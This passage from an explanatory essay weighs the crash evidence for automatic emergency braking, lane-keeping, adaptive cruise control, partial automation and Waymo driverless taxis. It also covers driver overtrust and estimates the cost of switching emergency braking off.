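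PARTS did not know how far each car had driven, so it estimated exposure from crashes that emergency braking cannot affect. Suppose that for every 200 of these crashes, cars without the feature run into the vehicle ahead 100 times and cars with it do so 51 times. The feature then seems to have prevented 49% of these collisions with the vehicle ahead. This could mislead if people who buy equipped cars are especially good at keeping their distance, though PARTS adjusted for differences such as drivers' ages and the weather. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that an analysis using each vehicle's mileage gave a similar result, 50% compared with 48% for the crash-based method. Because PARTS counted only crashes in which the car hit the one ahead, its figures don't show whether needless braking gets cars hit from behind.

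The evidence for lane-keeping is weaker. Lane departure warning alone did not significantly reduce crashes in which a single car left the road. Cars that could also correct the steering had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and 9.2% fewer that caused moderate or worse injuries.

These figures understate the benefit to people who use the feature, because PARTS knew which cars were equipped with it but not whether drivers had it switched on. If 51% of drivers had lane-keeping on, as in IIHS's 2016 inspections, a 5.3% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 10% for those who used it. At the 87% found in 2023, the reduction would be about 6%. Both calculations assume that drivers who switch it off are otherwise just as likely to leave the road as those who keep it on.

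Haghani and colleagues rank the two features in the opposite order, citing an international study in which lane-keeping assist reduced crash rates by 19.1% and emergency braking by 10.7%. The braking figure includes crashes at intersections, which may be harder to prevent than rear-end crashes. The difference between the lane-keeping estimates is harder to explain, so a driver can't be sure whether the feature would prevent one relevant crash in twenty or one in five.

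Some of the benefit goes to people outside the car, and a driver who considers only her own safety would overlook it. In the PARTS data, cars whose emergency braking detects pedestrians had 8.5% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle (confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%).

Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas in which the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, found that features such as emergency braking and lane departure prevention reduced insurance claims. The benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated the features.

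### Adaptive cruise control and partial automation

Adaptive cruise control may not make driving safer. Haghani and colleagues report that some studies link it to 8% more crashes, possibly because drivers rely on it too much, use it in complex traffic or pay less attention. Conventional cruise control, which only holds a set speed, was linked to 12% more crashes.

Other evidence is inconclusive. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared crash rates per mile for Nissan Rogues with different features. On motorways, Rogues with both adaptive cruise control and emergency braking had 10% fewer rear-end crashes than those with emergency braking alone. The confidence interval ran from 31% fewer to 18% more, so adaptive cruise control may have either reduced or increased these crashes.

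In an earlier HLDI study of BMWs, claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower for cars with emergency braking and 25% lower for cars that also had adaptive cruise control. But Cicchino found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds. The extra reduction may have come from the better emergency braking.

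Partial automation at first seemed to help in the Rogues when Cicchino compared cars that had it with cars that had only emergency braking or lane correction.

| Crashes | Difference on motorways | Difference on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | −26% | −43% |
| Leaving the lane | −25% | −31% |

The differences were larger on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have used the system, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the result. Lane departures on motorways differed more in the dark than in daylight, which suggests that some of the cars with partial automation had better headlights. In BMWs, adding partial automation to lane correction was associated with 11% fewer lane departures on motorways, which could easily be due to chance. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls partial automation "a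 convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

These studies cannot rule out a benefit. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and Cicchino did not know when drivers had the system on. In one trial she cites, Volvo drivers used partial automation for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If a system halved crashes while it was on, but drivers used it for 20% of their miles, the overall crash rate would fall by only 10%, which studies of this size could easily miss.

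The possible gain is also limited. In 2021, rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of US police-reported crashes, and emergency braking and lane correction already prevent some such crashes. So a driver who switches off lane centring on the motorway is probably not making a safety mistake, as long as she leaves emergency braking on.

### Driverless taxis

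Driverless taxis have much better evidence of a safety benefit than partial automation, though nearly all of it concerns Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Operators of driverless cars had to report even tiny scrapes, while people often don't report crashes at all. So the researchers read the operators' reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

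This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the two rates were about equal. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common overall, partly because nearly half the Waymo cars that crashed were empty.

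Waymo itself reports larger reductions in crashes. An earlier peer-reviewed study by the company found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, though Waymo (2025) cautions that this rested on a small number of events. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious or worse injuries. The 95% reduction means about 3 such crashes where human rates would predict about 58.

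The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but adjusting for that would raise the 1.27 only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The two also count Waymo's own crashes differently. Waymo's cars look much safer by both estimates, with 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by Teoh and colleagues' figures and 90% fewer by Waymo's.

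Less is known about other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators. Its results match Waymo's on which crashes driverless cars avoid best, such as those at intersections, but they do not measure how often the cars crash.

None of these comparisons covers motorways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. They also don't compare the car with a taxi driver, which is the comparison that matters to a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and one with a driver. Waymo says no public data allow that comparison across a wide range of crashes.

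### The case for refusing

A careful driver may object that average crash rates are a poor guide to her own risk. The human drivers Waymo is compared with include people who were drunk, distracted or aggressive, and she may be none of these. The objection is weaker for emergency braking, which adds to her own care instead of replacing it. If she runs into other cars a quarter as often as the average driver, halving that risk still helps her, but only a quarter as much as it helps the average driver.

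Whether refusing a driverless car is a mistake depends on how much better than average the driver is. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main cause of 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. Human drivers are involved in 4.06 crashes per million miles. Since the average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, an average driver is the main cause of about 2.3 crashes over that distance. By this rough estimate, Waymo's cars cause about 9 crashes for every 100 that average drivers cause. The median American in the first survey by Shariff and colleagues thought she would cause 34 for every 100 caused by average drivers. Even if she were right, the car would cause fewer crashes than she would. However, the judgements about blame relied on the companies' own reports, many of which lacked detail.

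Unusual roads are a better reason to refuse automation. PARTS found that the effect of emergency braking varied with the weather, light, speed limit and driver's age, and also reports in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that performance varies across real-world conditions. A driver who mostly uses unmarked country lanes may get little from lane-keeping, whatever its average benefit. She could still leave it on for other roads if the car makes that easy.

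Drivers can also correctly say that nobody has explained the limits of these systems to them. Haghani and colleagues report that many people learn by trial and error. Young men who consider themselves technically sophisticated often know less about the features than others but are more confident in what they know. Poor explanations are a strong reason to be wary of partial automation, because a driver can't supervise it properly without knowing where it fails. They matter less for emergency braking, which doesn't require the driver to do anything differently.

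IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising partial automation can wear down a driver's attention. If a driver knows her mind wanders after twenty minutes of watching the car steer, she fails the second condition of the test, and switching the automation off is the safer choice.

She may also be held responsible for what the car does. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) points out that drivers remain legally responsible under partial automation even though they control the car less actively, and that manufacturers often use disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility.

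This can change the decision even for someone with accurate beliefs. In the earlier example, the driver's actual average loss per trip was 0.1 units with lane centring and 0.3 when steering by hand. If taking the blame raised her loss from each of the car's errors from 100 units to 400, her average loss with lane centring would rise to 0.4, and she would do better to steer. Blame isn't a reason to switch off emergency braking, because she is responsible for running into the car ahead whether or not the feature is on, and the feature makes that less likely. A passenger in a driverless taxi isn't driving, so she has little reason to fear being blamed for a crash.

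### When drivers trust the car too much

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, sped up and hit a barrier, killing the driver. He did not brake or steer away, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. The Board attributed the crash to Autopilot's limits as well as to his distraction and overreliance on it. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, describe this crash and a 2016 Tesla crash as cases in which drivers stayed inattentive despite warnings.

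Cai and colleagues also tracked the gaze of 34 people in a simulator. The participants looked mostly at the road when they were driving, but spent long periods looking at a tablet that showed what the car was doing when it drove itself. Cai and colleagues cite another study in which drivers directed 75.4% of their gaze to the road in manual driving and 41.2% under automation. The simulated car was at Level 3, so looking away was not necessarily misuse. But Cicchino cites several studies in which drivers using partial automation, who do have to supervise, looked away from the road more often and for longer than when driving manually.

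Looking away is most dangerous when the automation fails without warning. George and colleagues had 24 people overtake slower traffic in a simulator while the car helped to steer. On every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect, without alerting the driver. Drivers felt less in control when the steering resisted them or seemed to conflict with what they were trying to do, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions helped. The researchers had told them that the automation might cause a collision and that they would have to intervene. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year gets no such warning, so she may react more slowly.

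Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of over 1,000 people working in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology. Thirty percent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The brake manufacturer Brembo paid for the survey, which measured opinions rather than crashes.

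Advertising of this kind raises drivers' trust without improving the car. The added trust can cause crashes if the driver has to catch the car's errors. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Situation | Dangerous errors by the car per 100,000 hours | Share the driver catches | Crashes per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | None | None | 2 |
| Partial automation, watched closely | 100 | 99% | 1 |
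| The same automation, trusted more | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Better automation, trusted even more | 50 | 90% | 5 |

In this example, the automation halves crashes for a driver who watches closely and catches 99% of the car's errors. If an advertisement persuades her to relax a little and she catches only 95%, she crashes five times as often. If her attention then slips further, to 90%, halving the car's errors doesn't reduce her crashes. Automation is safer than driving by hand only if she catches more than 98% of the original car's errors, or 96% of the improved car's.

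A campaign to make drivers trust partial automation could therefore get more people to use it and make each of them less safe. Greater trust in emergency braking is less risky, because the driver is still driving. She might follow other cars more closely, but PARTS counted crashes on real roads, so its estimate already includes the effect of any such change.

### What switching off emergency braking costs

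Emergency braking is the feature with the best evidence, so the harm from not using it is the easiest to estimate. The estimate below is for the United States.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with emergency braking | 100 million | Round figure |
| Distance per car | 12,000 miles a year | Round figure |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 3.3 per million miles | National figures for 2022, cited by Waymo |
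| Share of these that ran into the vehicle ahead | 7.6% | PARTS |
| Share of those crashes that killed or seriously injured someone | 1% | PARTS, cars without emergency braking |
| Reduction with emergency braking | 49.1% of all, 41.8% of fatal or serious | PARTS |

If all these drivers switched the feature off, their cars would run into the vehicle ahead about 300,000 times a year (1.2 trillion miles × 3.3 per million × 7.6%). If 5% did, they would have about 15,000 of these crashes, and emergency braking would have prevented about 7,400 (49.1%).

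| Drivers who switch it off | Extra crashes a year | Extra fatal or serious crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 13 |
| 5% | 7,400 | 63 |
| 20% | 29,500 | 250 |

IIHS's 2016 inspections suggest that fewer than 10% of American drivers switch the feature off, while 21.3% of respondents to the Dick Lovett survey in Britain said they disable it. The estimate is probably low because it leaves out crashes that nobody reported to the police, and because some of the cars behind the 7.6% already had emergency braking. It could be too high if drivers who switch the feature off are unusually careful, or if they do so because it works badly in their cars.

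Leaving emergency braking on would save an average driver from running into another vehicle about once in 680 years. If she counted such a crash as a loss of $20,000, the protection would be worth about $29 a year to her, and a few frightening false alarms could easily bother her more than that. Switching it off might not be a mistake if only her own interests counted, but the people in the vehicle ahead can be hurt too, and they have no say in the decision.
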